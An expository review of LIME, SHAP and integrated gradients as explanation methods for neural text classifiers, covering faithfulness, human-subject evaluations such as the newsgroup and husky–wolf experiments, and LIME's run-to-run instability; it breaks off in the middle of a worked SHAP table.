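# LIME, SHAP and Global Surrogates as Aids to Understanding Neural Text Classifiers

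## Text classifiers, word attributions and tests of understanding

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative, or genuine or fake, with a confidence between 0 and 1. Many classifiers are neural networks, and even the people who build them cannot tell by inspection why a given text ended up in a given class. LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) explain one prediction at a time. They give each word in the text a score, called its attribution, for how much it pushed the prediction towards or away from the class. A global surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate the classifier, and it serves as an explanation of the classifier as a whole. These explanations are meant for people, so the most important evidence comes from experiments in which people try to use them.

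### From a sentence to a confidence

Google researchers released BERT, the best known of the networks behind these classifiers, in 2018. They pretrained it by having it fill in missing words across a large body of text. To turn it into a classifier, a developer adds a small final layer, called the classification head, and continues the training on texts that people have labelled, which is called fine-tuning. In *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, Wu and Ong (2021) fine-tuned BERT separately on two sets of movie reviews, one of restaurant reviews and one of tweets, producing four sentiment classifiers.

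*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), which presents a toolkit for comparing attribution methods, includes a one-line film review that a BERT-style model misclassified, "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie". Such a model first cuts the review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Each of the model's layers then recomputes every token's list as a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, so after a few layers the numbers at the position of "masterpiece" also depend on "how not to". After the last layer, the classification head condenses the result into one raw score per class, and a standard function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For example, invented raw scores of 2 for positive and −1 for negative would give a probability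 of 0.95 for positive.

A linear text classifier can be understood, up to a point, by reading its weights. Every word in the vocabulary has a weight, and the prediction depends on the sum of the weights of the words present. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes two properties that people want from a readable model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. A BERT-style model has neither property, because it has many millions of weights, and each one multiplies a coordinate of a token's vector in some layer, a quantity that nobody has a name for.

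Lipton did not think linear models were necessarily interpretable either. A model with a very large number of inputs is too big for a person to keep in mind, and its weights can change sign depending on which inputs are chosen. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immunodeficiency. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses Lipton's categories to sort models, and it limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can follow them.

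### What an explanation can claim to be

A linear classifier that adds 1.5 for "masterpiece" and subtracts 0.2 for "not" has its explanation built in. If a BERT-style model classifies a review as positive and LIME is then used to highlight "masterpiece", the highlight is a post-hoc explanation. Lipton noted that post-hoc explanations are attractive because they don't require giving up any accuracy.

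Explanations also differ in scope. "The model classified this review as positive because of 'masterpiece'" is a local explanation, while "the model is more likely to predict positive whenever a word of praise occurs, even in irony" is a global one. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) suggested that people need global explanations when they look for bias or want scientific understanding, and local ones when they need a justification for a particular decision.

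The most troublesome distinction is between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model relies on, and plausibility, which is how reasonable it looks to people. Suppose the model called the review positive because of the word "movie", which happened to appear more often in positive training reviews. Highlighting "movie" would then be faithful but look unreasonable, whereas people would find a highlight on "masterpiece" plausible even though the model did not rely on that word. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that confusing the two is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a convincing explanation for the model's real grounds. They also argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already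 knew how the model worked would not need one. In their view, claims that a model is inherently interpretable also need to be verified.

So researchers measure faithfulness indirectly, often by deleting the highest-scoring words and checking whether the model's performance drops sharply. Wu and Ong did this with four attribution methods. For three of them, accuracy fell steadily as words were removed; the fourth, which traces the network's attention weights, performed about as poorly as deleting words at random. However, texts with many words missing are unlike anything in the training data. Dhaini and colleagues partially obscure words instead, because complete deletion is inaccurate. When they compared eight methods on one sentiment classifier, DeepLIFT came out best on faithfulness overall and SHAP came out best on plausibility. The comparison covers only one model and one set of movie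 reviews, but it shows that the most faithful method is not always the most plausible. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available measures of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg had expected perfect faithfulness to be unattainable and called for measuring it by degree, for particular tasks or types of input.

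### Integrated gradients and Anchors

Besides LIME and SHAP, two other methods are common in the experiments. Integrated gradients starts from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes by a tiny amount. Used directly as a score, the gradient can miss important words. When the model's confidence has levelled off near 1, tiny changes to the input barely affect the output, so the gradient is close to zero even for the words that raised the confidence.

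Sundararajan, Taly and Yan got round this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) by starting from a blank input, the baseline, moving in a straight line to the real input, and adding up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the confidence in the chosen class, $x$ holds all the embedding numbers of the text, $x'$ is the baseline (for text, embeddings of all zeros), and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. A word's score is often the sum of $\mathrm{IG}_i$ over the numbers in its embedding. In practice the program replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of points on the line.

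The scores have a property called completeness, which means that for a differentiable $F$ they add up exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$ (*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, 2018). If the confidence in "positive" is 0.50 on the blank input and 0.95 on the review, the word scores sum to 0.45. The 2017 paper recommends a baseline on which the output is near zero. With two classes, a baseline can meet this condition for only one of them, because a blank text with confidence 0 in "positive" has confidence 1 in "negative".

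Such scores can leave out whether words count together or separately, as a toy case shows. Let two words have the values $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and let the output be their product, so that the words count only together. Along the straight line, the gradient for each word equals $\alpha$, which averages to 1/2, so each word scores 1/2. If the output is instead the average of the two values, each word counts on its own but still scores 1/2. Deleting one word lowers the output to 0 in the product model but only to 1/2 in the averaging model, and a reader who has only the scores cannot tell which will happen. Jacovi and Goldberg list the independence of the contributions as an assumption behind all highlighting of words, without endorsing it.

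Anchors explains a prediction with a short rule, such as "if the review contains *masterpiece*, the model predicts positive". *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes how Anchors samples altered copies of the text to find words that, when present, make the prediction highly likely to stay the same.

### Understanding, trust and repair

Researchers have claimed that people who see attributions will understand the model, trust it when they should, and be able to repair it.

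Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, found that papers on attribution commonly give better understanding as a motive but seldom test for it. Many offer only a few examples in which the highlighted words match the author's intuition, which is evidence only that the attributions are plausible.

Lipton asked what it means to trust a model. If trust means confidence that the model is accurate, one can measure the accuracy and needs no explanation. He found a narrower sense more useful, in which people know which inputs the model tends to get right and whether it will perform well in conditions that differ from the training data. In this sense, an explanation has to make people rely on the model's correct predictions and doubt its wrong ones, rather than simply trust it more.

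Lipton illustrates the need for repair with a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk because such patients in the training data had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them low priority. Text classifiers can learn similar shortcuts, relying on words that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to it. A developer who finds a shortcut can remove it, and Dhaini and colleagues list debugging among the uses of their toolkit. Faithfulness matters a great deal here, since removing a word that only appeared to cause the problem changes nothing. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues doubt that much of this happens. They write in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that explanations rarely influence real work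 and that people often generate them and then discard them.

Evidence that word attributions convince users or improve their performance on a task does not show that users understand the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a fraudulent system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the content words more convincing, so they would rely on the model more often when it was right and do better at their task without learning anything about how the model works.

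### Ways of testing understanding

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted tests by how close they come to real use. The closest are experiments with experts doing their own work, such as doctors making diagnoses. Simplified tasks with lay people cost less and allow more participants. Formal measures that involve no people, such as the number of words in an explanation, cost the least, but Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended them mainly for types of model that human experiments had already validated. Most of the experiments on text classifiers use simplified tasks with lay people.

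In forward simulation, a participant reads a new text and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For example, the participant might read "Two hours I will never get back" and guess whether the classifier will label it positive or negative. The name comes from "simulatability", a term whose meaning has shifted somewhat since Lipton. In these experiments it means how well a person can predict the output without having to work through the calculation.

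In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of counterfactual simulation, the participant sees a text, the model's output and an explanation, and has to say what to change in the text to get a different output. Hase and Bansal turned this into a prediction task because it is easier to run on a large scale. The experimenters edit the text (for example, replacing "masterpiece" with "lesson"), and the participant predicts the model's output for the edited text.

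Arora and colleagues again had people do the editing. Participants rewrote hotel reviews to lower a classifier's confidence in its original answer, but the edited review had to describe the same experience of the hotel. The researchers reasoned that a person may have learned a few words that matter without knowing how everything combines into a prediction, and so might fail at simulation but still do well at editing. Editing also gives a finer measurement, because confidence can fall by any amount, while a guess is only right or wrong.

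Researchers can get closer to the question of trust by showing people the explanations of two models and asking which model is better. Arora and colleagues credit Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni with such a test in 2019. In the forced choice that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe, people instead pick the better of two *explanations*, which measures how much the explanations appeal to them.

Subjective ratings also measure appeal. They are the easiest data to collect, but a poor guide to whether an explanation helps. Hase and Bansal found no sign that the explanations people rated highly were the ones that helped them predict the model's output. Buçinca and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, warn that simplified tasks that stand in for real decisions can mislead too, so simulation tests also call for some caution.

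### Leaked answers and control groups

Doshi-Velez and Kim's original form of forward simulation is flawed because participants see the text and its explanation before predicting the output, and many explanations contain the output. The LIME explanations that Hase and Bansal showed their participants listed the selected words with their weights, the sum of the weights and the predicted output. A participant who saw one while predicting could get full marks by copying the answer. Removing the predicted output helps only a little, because if most of the highlighted words count towards "positive", the answer is probably positive. With integrated gradients, completeness means that anyone who knows the baseline output can add up the scores and recover the exact confidence.

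The remedy is to show explanations while people are learning about the model and withhold them during the test, but people then have to remember what they learned. Participants in Hase and Bansal's study reported that this was hard, and Arora and colleagues responded by putting one test review after every two training reviews.

Participants can also predict a model's output without understanding the model, by guessing the true answer. If a sentiment classifier is right on 90% of texts, a participant who ignores the model and judges the sentiment of each text will match it on about 90%. Hase and Bansal removed this advantage by balancing the test between texts the model got right and texts it got wrong. Arora and colleagues chose a task that people are bad at, telling fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. People get about 60% right, compared with 50% for random guessing.

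A high score on a test of understanding is weak evidence that explanations helped, because people also learn about a classifier by watching its predictions, and they improve with practice. The experiment therefore needs a control group that sees the same texts and predictions without explanations, so that any difference between the groups can be attributed to the explanations. In the hotel review experiment, the control participants could also edit the reviews and watch the confidence change, and lacked only the highlighting.

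Some researchers want a stricter comparison than a control with no explanation. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) believe that almost any explanation will look better than none, so beating that control is weak evidence that an explanation is good. This is not a measured result, and it seems more likely to hold for ratings than for simulation with the explanations withheld. A placebo, an explanation that looks right but carries no information about the model, would show whether it holds in a given experiment. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainability papers with user studies and report that most lack features such as a comparison with a baseline or placebo explanations.

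### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, examined how common human tests are. They searched Scopus, a large index of scientific papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Of these, 253 had a phrase in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people, such as "human feedback" or "user interview". They read the 253 and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237 papers, 128 included some evaluation with human participants, which is 54% of the 237 and 0.7% of all the papers in the search.

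Some of the reported figures disagree, but not by enough to change the 0.7%. The published papers (13,839) and preprints (4,394) add up to 18,233, which is 21 short of the stated total. The 54% appears elsewhere in the paper as 56%. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the authors work, gives 126 papers in its own account instead of 128.

The search terms are a bigger problem. They combine "human" or "user" with words like "experiment", "test", "evaluation" and "interview", but not with "study". The search therefore missed any paper whose abstract mentions a "user study" and uses none of the other phrases. Suh and colleagues did not read the other 18,001 papers, and the 0.7% counts them all as having no human test. The figure is therefore a lower bound, and other counts suggest that the true share is much higher. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) lists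 220 papers with user studies between January 2012 and July 2022 alone. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) covers a narrower selection of 97 from five years. The 607 papers of Pičulin and colleagues would make up 3.3% of Suh's total, but the comparison is rough because the two teams searched differently. Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, about one in five of which included an evaluation with users.

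"Fewer than 1%" is thus probably too low, but "a minority" is correct by all of these counts. Not all of the 128 papers are good evidence. Thirteen do not report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the result explainable, which is a question about plausibility.

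## LIME and the newsgroup experiments of 2016

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains a prediction by deleting words from the text and recording how the classifier's confidence changes. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so the same program works on a linear model or a BERT-style network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method and tested it on people in three experiments. By January 2025, 21,343 papers had cited theirs, according to Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*

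### From a text to a short list of words

LIME starts by listing the distinct words in the text. It then represents any version of the text as a row of numbers, with a 1 for each listed word that is present and a 0 for each that is absent, so the original text is all ones. The classifier may use embeddings or any other representation internally, but the explanation uses words because people can read them.

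Next, LIME makes altered copies of the text, or perturbations. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the released program does this. For a text with $d$ distinct words, it draws a number between 1 and $d$, picks that many words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. It makes 5,000 copies by default. Every number of deletions is equally likely, so the average copy loses about half its words. Copies of "I hate this movie" include "I this movie" and "I movie". Such ungrammatical copies become a problem with networks that read words in context.

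By default, the LIME package deletes every occurrence of a word together, which suits classifiers that only count words. For classifiers that use word order, such as BERT-style models, users can choose another setting, described in the documentation, that treats each occurrence separately and puts a placeholder where a word is removed.

The program then sends each copy $z$ to the classifier, records the confidence $f(z)$, and gives the copy a weight according to how close it is to the original text $x$:

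$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

For text, the distance $D$ is the cosine distance between the two rows of ones and zeros, and $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the weight then depends only on the share of words deleted. At the default width, their formula gives a weight of 0.98 to a copy that has lost a tenth of its words, 0.50 to one that has lost half, and 0.02 to one that has lost nine tenths. Texts with half their words missing therefore still have a good deal of influence, so the neighbourhood is only loosely local.

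LIME's default kernel width is 0.25, but there seems to be no principled way to choose the width, and the choice can change the explanation. In one example, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2.

LIME now looks for a linear model $g$ that reproduces the recorded confidences from the ones and zeros, $z'$, of each copy. The loss is the squared error, with nearby copies counting more:

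$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

The explanation is the model $\hat{g}$ that minimises this loss plus a penalty $\Omega$ for complexity:

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_{g \in G} \big[\,\Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)\,\big]$$

For text, $G$ contains the linear models, and $\Omega$ is zero if $g$ uses at most $K$ words and infinite if it uses more, which rules out long explanations. Finding the best $K$ words would mean comparing too many combinations, so Ribeiro and colleagues select them with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so pushes many of them to exactly zero. The penalty starts out so strong that every weight is zero, and the program relaxes it until $K$ words have nonzero weights. It then refits the weights of those words by weighted least squares, without the penalty, and uses them as the attributions.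 The current package no longer uses Lasso by default. It adds words one at a time if the user wants six or fewer, and otherwise fits all the words and keeps those with the largest weights. One version of SHAP keeps the regression but changes how the copies are weighted.

A word's weight is roughly the average change in confidence when LIME removes that word while randomly keeping or removing other words. Averaging loses information, as it did with integrated gradients. Of the two toy models discussed earlier, one multiplies the values of two words and the other averages them. If all four combinations of present and absent count equally, LIME gives each word a weight of 1/2 in both models. The only sign of a problem is the fit of the linear model, which matches the averaging model exactly but predicts 0.75 for the multiplying model on the full text, where the true output is 1. Ribeiro and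 colleagues acknowledged that a classifier can be too non-linear, even close to the text, for any linear explanation to be faithful. They suggested estimating the fit and showing it to the user, and the package returns such a figure with the weights.

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME gives sensible explanations for simple classifiers. On a linear model, the weight LIME assigns to a word is approximately the word's coefficient in the model times its value in the text. On small decision trees, the decisive words get large weights. The proofs leave out the step that selects $K$ words and do not extend to transformers.

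### The atheism example

Researchers have long used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 20,000 messages from online discussion groups, to compare text classifiers. Ribeiro used it in *LIME*, an introduction he posted in April 2016. He trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. With 500 trees, it classified 92.4% of the test messages correctly.

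He then explained one message that the forest had correctly labelled as atheism, with a probability of 0.57. The six words in the explanation included "Host" and "NNTP", which come from the technical header of the message and have nothing to do with religion. Their weights were 0.14 and 0.12, so the linear model predicts that without them the probability would be

$$0.57 - 0.14 - 0.12 = 0.31$$

Ribeiro reports that removing the two words brought the forest's probability close to 0.31, though he does not give the exact value. At 0.31 the label changes to Christianity, so the forest had been right because of those header words. Any LIME user can make the same check with one more query to the classifier.

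Another header word, "Posting", occurred in 21.6% of the training messages, and only two of those messages were about Christianity. The test messages had the same pattern, so the shortcut worked on them too and test accuracy could not reveal it.

### SP-LIME

Each LIME explanation covers one message, but someone deciding whether to use a classifier needs to know how it handles many. Few people will read hundreds of explanations, so Ribeiro and colleagues added SP-LIME, for "submodular pick". It selects a small number $B$ of texts whose explanations together cover as many important words as possible.

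The procedure first runs LIME on a large set of texts and stores the absolute weight of word $j$ in the explanation of text $i$ as $W_{ij}$. The overall importance of a word is $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$, so words that explain many texts score higher. The coverage of a selection $V$ is the total importance of the words that occur in at least one of its explanations:

$$c(V,W,I) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\big[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\big]\, I_j$$

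Suppose the explanations of messages A and B both contain "Posting" and "Host", while that of message C contains only "God". If SP-LIME can pick two messages, it might pick A first. B would then add nothing, because its words are already covered, so SP-LIME picks C even if "God" has a small weight.

Finding the best selection is computationally hard, but a greedy algorithm that always adds the text with the largest gain reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. Most of the computation goes into the explanations. At the package's defaults, SP-LIME explains 1,000 texts with 5,000 queries each, for a total of five million predictions, and shows the user five of those texts. The user still has to work out from those five how the classifier behaves in general.

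### Tests with simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME without human subjects, on positive and negative reviews of books and DVDs. To measure faithfulness, they trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew in advance which words mattered. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to models that depend on a few separate words, but BERT-style models are very different.

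Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin also simulated a person choosing between two random forests. They added ten artificial words to the reviews. Each word was twice as common in one class as in the other in the training and validation data, but equally common in both classes in the test data. They kept pairs of forests whose validation accuracy was almost identical and whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. The simulated user distrusted every artificial word that appeared in an explanation and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on such words. SP-LIME led to the right choice more often than the alternatives. When the user saw only a few reviews, it did much better than LIME applied to randomly picked reviews.

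However, the simulated user could always recognise an artificial word. Real people may not be able to do the same, depending on the shortcut.

### Choosing between two classifiers

For the first experiment with people, Ribeiro and colleagues returned to the newsgroup messages about atheism and Christianity and trained two support vector machines, a kind of classifier that was common before neural networks became dominant. They trained one on the original messages and the other on a cleaned version, from which they had removed many of the words that would not carry over to other texts. To measure how well the two classifiers worked outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages on each subject.

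| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup messages | Accuracy on new religion pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Choosing by newsgroup accuracy would mean picking the wrong classifier. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who had a basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning. Each saw six messages, with explanations of up to six words from both classifiers side by side, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. Each of the four conditions had 100 people. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simple greedy method that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes, and the messages came either from the submodular pick or from a random draw.

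Workers were good at identifying the better classifier in all four conditions. They did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and the submodular pick helped a great deal with both.

All four conditions included explanations, so the experiment does not measure how much explanations helped. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study by Groce and colleagues in which participants failed to notice the problems in the newsgroup data even after looking at many of a classifier's mistakes. This makes it likely that people would not have found the problems from the raw messages alone, but the two studies used different tasks. The good results with the greedy method also suggest that LIME's details were not essential, and that almost any reasonable list of influential words would have drawn attention to "Posting".

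The flaw was also easy to spot, because people can see that "Host" is a strange reason for calling a message atheist without knowing how a classifier works. If a classifier relied on a word related to the subject, such as the name of a church that happened to occur mostly in one class, the flaw would be much harder to recognise. All 400 participants judged the same pair of classifiers, so the result is weak evidence of how often people would succeed with other pairs.

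### Deleting suspect words

In the second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether Mechanical Turk workers could repair the worse of the two classifiers. Ten workers each saw explanations for ten messages, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier once per worker, without the words that worker had marked, which produced ten new classifiers. Five new workers then did the same task for each of these, which produced 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250. The workers did not know about the religion pages on which the researchers measured the results.

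Accuracy on those pages rose over the rounds, and it rose more when SP-LIME chose the messages than when they were chosen at random. A round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of work. With SP-LIME, workers removed an average of 200 words on each path from the original classifier to a final one, and at least half of the workers agreed on 174 of them.

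This is the most convincing of the three experiments because it measures success by the repaired classifier's accuracy on texts from another source, rather than by people's opinions of the explanations. It shows that people who know nothing about machine learning can repair this kind of fault quickly.

The experiment does not show that the workers understood the classifier. They only had to decide whether each word was related to religion, which they could do without knowing how the classifier combines words. LIME helped by narrowing a large vocabulary to a few dozen words worth judging. Perhaps a plain list of the words most unevenly distributed between the two classes would have worked as well, but the experiment did not test this.

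The repair also suited the type of model, because removing a word from a support vector machine that takes single words as inputs removes exactly one input. A BERT-style model uses words in context, so removing one from the training texts leaves broken sentences. None of the text classifiers in these experiments was a neural network. In a short demonstration paper of the same name, Ribeiro and colleagues included LSTMs, an older kind of neural network for text, among the classifiers that visitors could explore, but they reported no results with people.

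### Huskies and wolves

In the third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression on image features from a neural network. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. They first saw the classifier's predictions for ten pictures, without explanations. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which showed only the parts of each picture that had most influenced the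 prediction, and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the students always saw the explanations second. By then they had spent more time with the pictures, and being asked the same question again was a hint that their first answer may have missed something. A control group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations would have shown how much of the change came from these two effects. It would be surprising if all of it did, since the explanations highlighted the snow.

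The fall in trust is harder to interpret. In Lipton's narrower sense, an explanation should help people tell when a model will work and when it will fail. All the students saw a bad classifier, so their trust would also have fallen if LIME's explanations made people suspicious of every classifier, including good ones.

### Different words on different runs

Two runs of LIME on the same text can return different words, because each run uses different randomly altered copies of the text. Ribeiro and colleagues nevertheless described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise.

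Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on single newsgroup messages, using a simple word-counting classifier. For one message about encryption, every run selected the same three words, "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". For a message from the atheism and Christianity groups, the selection could change from run to run. Zhang and colleagues considered the three encryption words relevant and the classifier therefore credible. This seems too generous, because two of the words were probably shortcuts. Netcom was an internet provider, and "sternlight" looks like the surname of somebody who posted in the newsgroup.

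A rough calculation shows why some lists are stable and others aren't. If the linear model typically misses the classifier's confidence by 0.1, then with 5,000 copies at the default width, the random error in each word's weight is about 0.004. A word with a weight of 0.14 will stay at the top in every run, while words with weights of 0.020 and 0.022 will often change places. The end of the list therefore varies most, and lists for long texts with many minor words vary more than lists for short texts.

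Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, used LIME to explain the predictions of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with between 1,000 and 7,000 altered copies of each text, and compared the results with the explanation from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 84.0% on one set of texts, 82.0% on another and 71.5% on film reviews. Explanations of longer documents were less similar. Because the number of copies varied, and some runs used far fewer than the default, these averages probably exaggerate the difference that a user would see between two ordinary runs. On film reviews, small changes in the number of copies made a large difference only below about 4,000.

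LIME's explanations vary more between runs on other kinds of data. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that occur in either. Two lists of five that share four have an index of 4/6, or 0.67. On a network that predicted sepsis from hospital records with 600 inputs, the average index over 20 runs of LIME was between 0.17 and 0.37, with 1,000 copies per run. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, show an image for which two runs had an index below 0.4 even with 16,384 copies.

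Tan and colleagues traced the problem in images to the weights given to the copies. They calculated that a copy with half of its 20 regions missing gets a weight of about $10^{-70}$, so nearly all the copies have almost no effect on the regression, and its penalty on large coefficients dominates the result. This explanation does not apply to text at the default settings, where a copy with half its words missing has a weight of 0.50. Mardaoui and Garreau also found that the penalty is negligible for texts with a few dozen distinct words. The remaining error for text is ordinary sampling error, which they proved shrinks to zero as the number of copies grows. Their proof is not a practical guide to how many copies are enough, because the number it requires includes a factor of $e^{10/\nu^2}$, where $\nu$ is the width. At the default width of 0.25, this factor alone is about $10^{69}$.

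### Repairs

The easiest way to get the same list on every run is to fix the random seed, the number that determines which words the program deletes. This makes an experiment reproducible, but another seed might have given a different list.

Zhou and colleagues' method, S-LIME, keeps drawing copies until the selection is reliable. Before adding each feature, it tests statistically whether the leading candidate would still beat the runner-up with a fresh set of copies. If not, it calculates how many copies it needs and starts again. On the sepsis network, this raised the average index to between 0.78 and 1.0, with up to 100,000 copies. No number of copies will separate two equally important features, so the program needs a limit on the number it draws.

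Other methods change where the copies come from. GLIME draws them closer to the original input, so few are wasted. DLIME uses examples from the training data and involves no randomness, but *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that DLIME may approximate the model badly where training examples are scarce. *ITL-LIME* (2025) also relies on real examples and reports perfect agreement between runs, compared with 0.79 for standard LIME in one of its tests. Perfect agreement is easy to achieve without randomness and does not measure faithfulness.

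The main obstacle to using LIME with large networks is computing time, nearly all of which goes into querying the classifier. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that limiting the number of queries is the best way to speed LIME up but makes its explanations less consistent. According to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), LIME remains popular despite its instability because it works with any model and is faster than calculating SHAP exactly. A developer who uses LIME on a BERT-style classifier can run it with several seeds and rely only on the words that appear in every explanation, though each additional run takes another 5,000 queries.

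## SHAP and the evidence first offered for it

LIME weights its altered copies of a text by a rule of thumb, whereas SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from a rule in game theory for dividing money fairly. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and supported it with a uniqueness theorem and two small experiments with people. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) had already used the same rule to explain single predictions in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*.

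### Dividing a total among players

In one experiment, Lundberg and Lee told participants about three men who earned money by answering questions. The group's profit depended only on the best score. The first man got five questions right, the second four and the third none, so the group made $5. Giving all of it to the first man seems unfair, because the second could have made $4 without him.

Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution to such problems in 1953. The players join the group one at a time, and each is credited with the amount by which the total rises when he joins. If the first man joins before the second, he adds $5 and the second adds nothing. If the second man joins before the first, he adds $4 and the first adds only $1. The third man never adds anything. Each man's Shapley value is his average credit over all possible orders, which is $3 for the first man, $2 for the second and $0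 for the third.

For $M$ players, let $N$ be the set of all of them and $v(S)$ the total that a subset $S$ would achieve alone. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is what $i$ adds to the group $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

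SHAP explains a text classifier by treating the words as the players. The value $v(S)$ is the classifier's confidence when only the words in $S$ are visible. The total divided among the words is the classifier's confidence on the full text minus its confidence with every word hidden.

### Working through "not bad"

Suppose a sentiment classifier has a confidence in "positive" of 0.5 for an empty text, 0.4 for "not", 0.1 for "bad" and 0.7 for "not bad". These numbers are invented, but a classifier that handles negation would behave roughly like this. There are only two orders in which the words can arrive. "Not" lowers the confidence by 0.1 if it comes first and raises it by 0.6 if it comes after "bad", and the same calculation works for "bad":

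$$\phi_{\text{not}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.7 - 0.1) = 0.25$$

$$\phi_{\text{bad}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.7 - 0.4) = -0.05$$

The two values add up to 0.2, which is the rise from 0.5 to 0.7.

A word's Shapley value is an average of its effects in situations that differ a great deal, so it need not equal the confidence lost when that word is removed from the full text, though readers may naturally interpret it that way. Subtracting the score of 0.25 for "not" from the full text's confidence of 0.7 gives 0.45, but the classifier's actual confidence for "bad" alone is 0.1. Subtracting the score of −0.05 for "bad" gives 0.75, but the confidence for "not" alone is 0.4. Both scores are nevertheless correct Shapley values.

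An ordinary linear regression that gives the four texts equal weight has the same slopes, 0.25 and −0.05, but starts from 0.325 instead of 0.5. (With two words the slopes always agree with the Shapley values. With three or more they usually don't.) Adding up the scores gives these predictions:

| Visible words | Classifier | Equal-weight linear fit | Sum of SHAP scores from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
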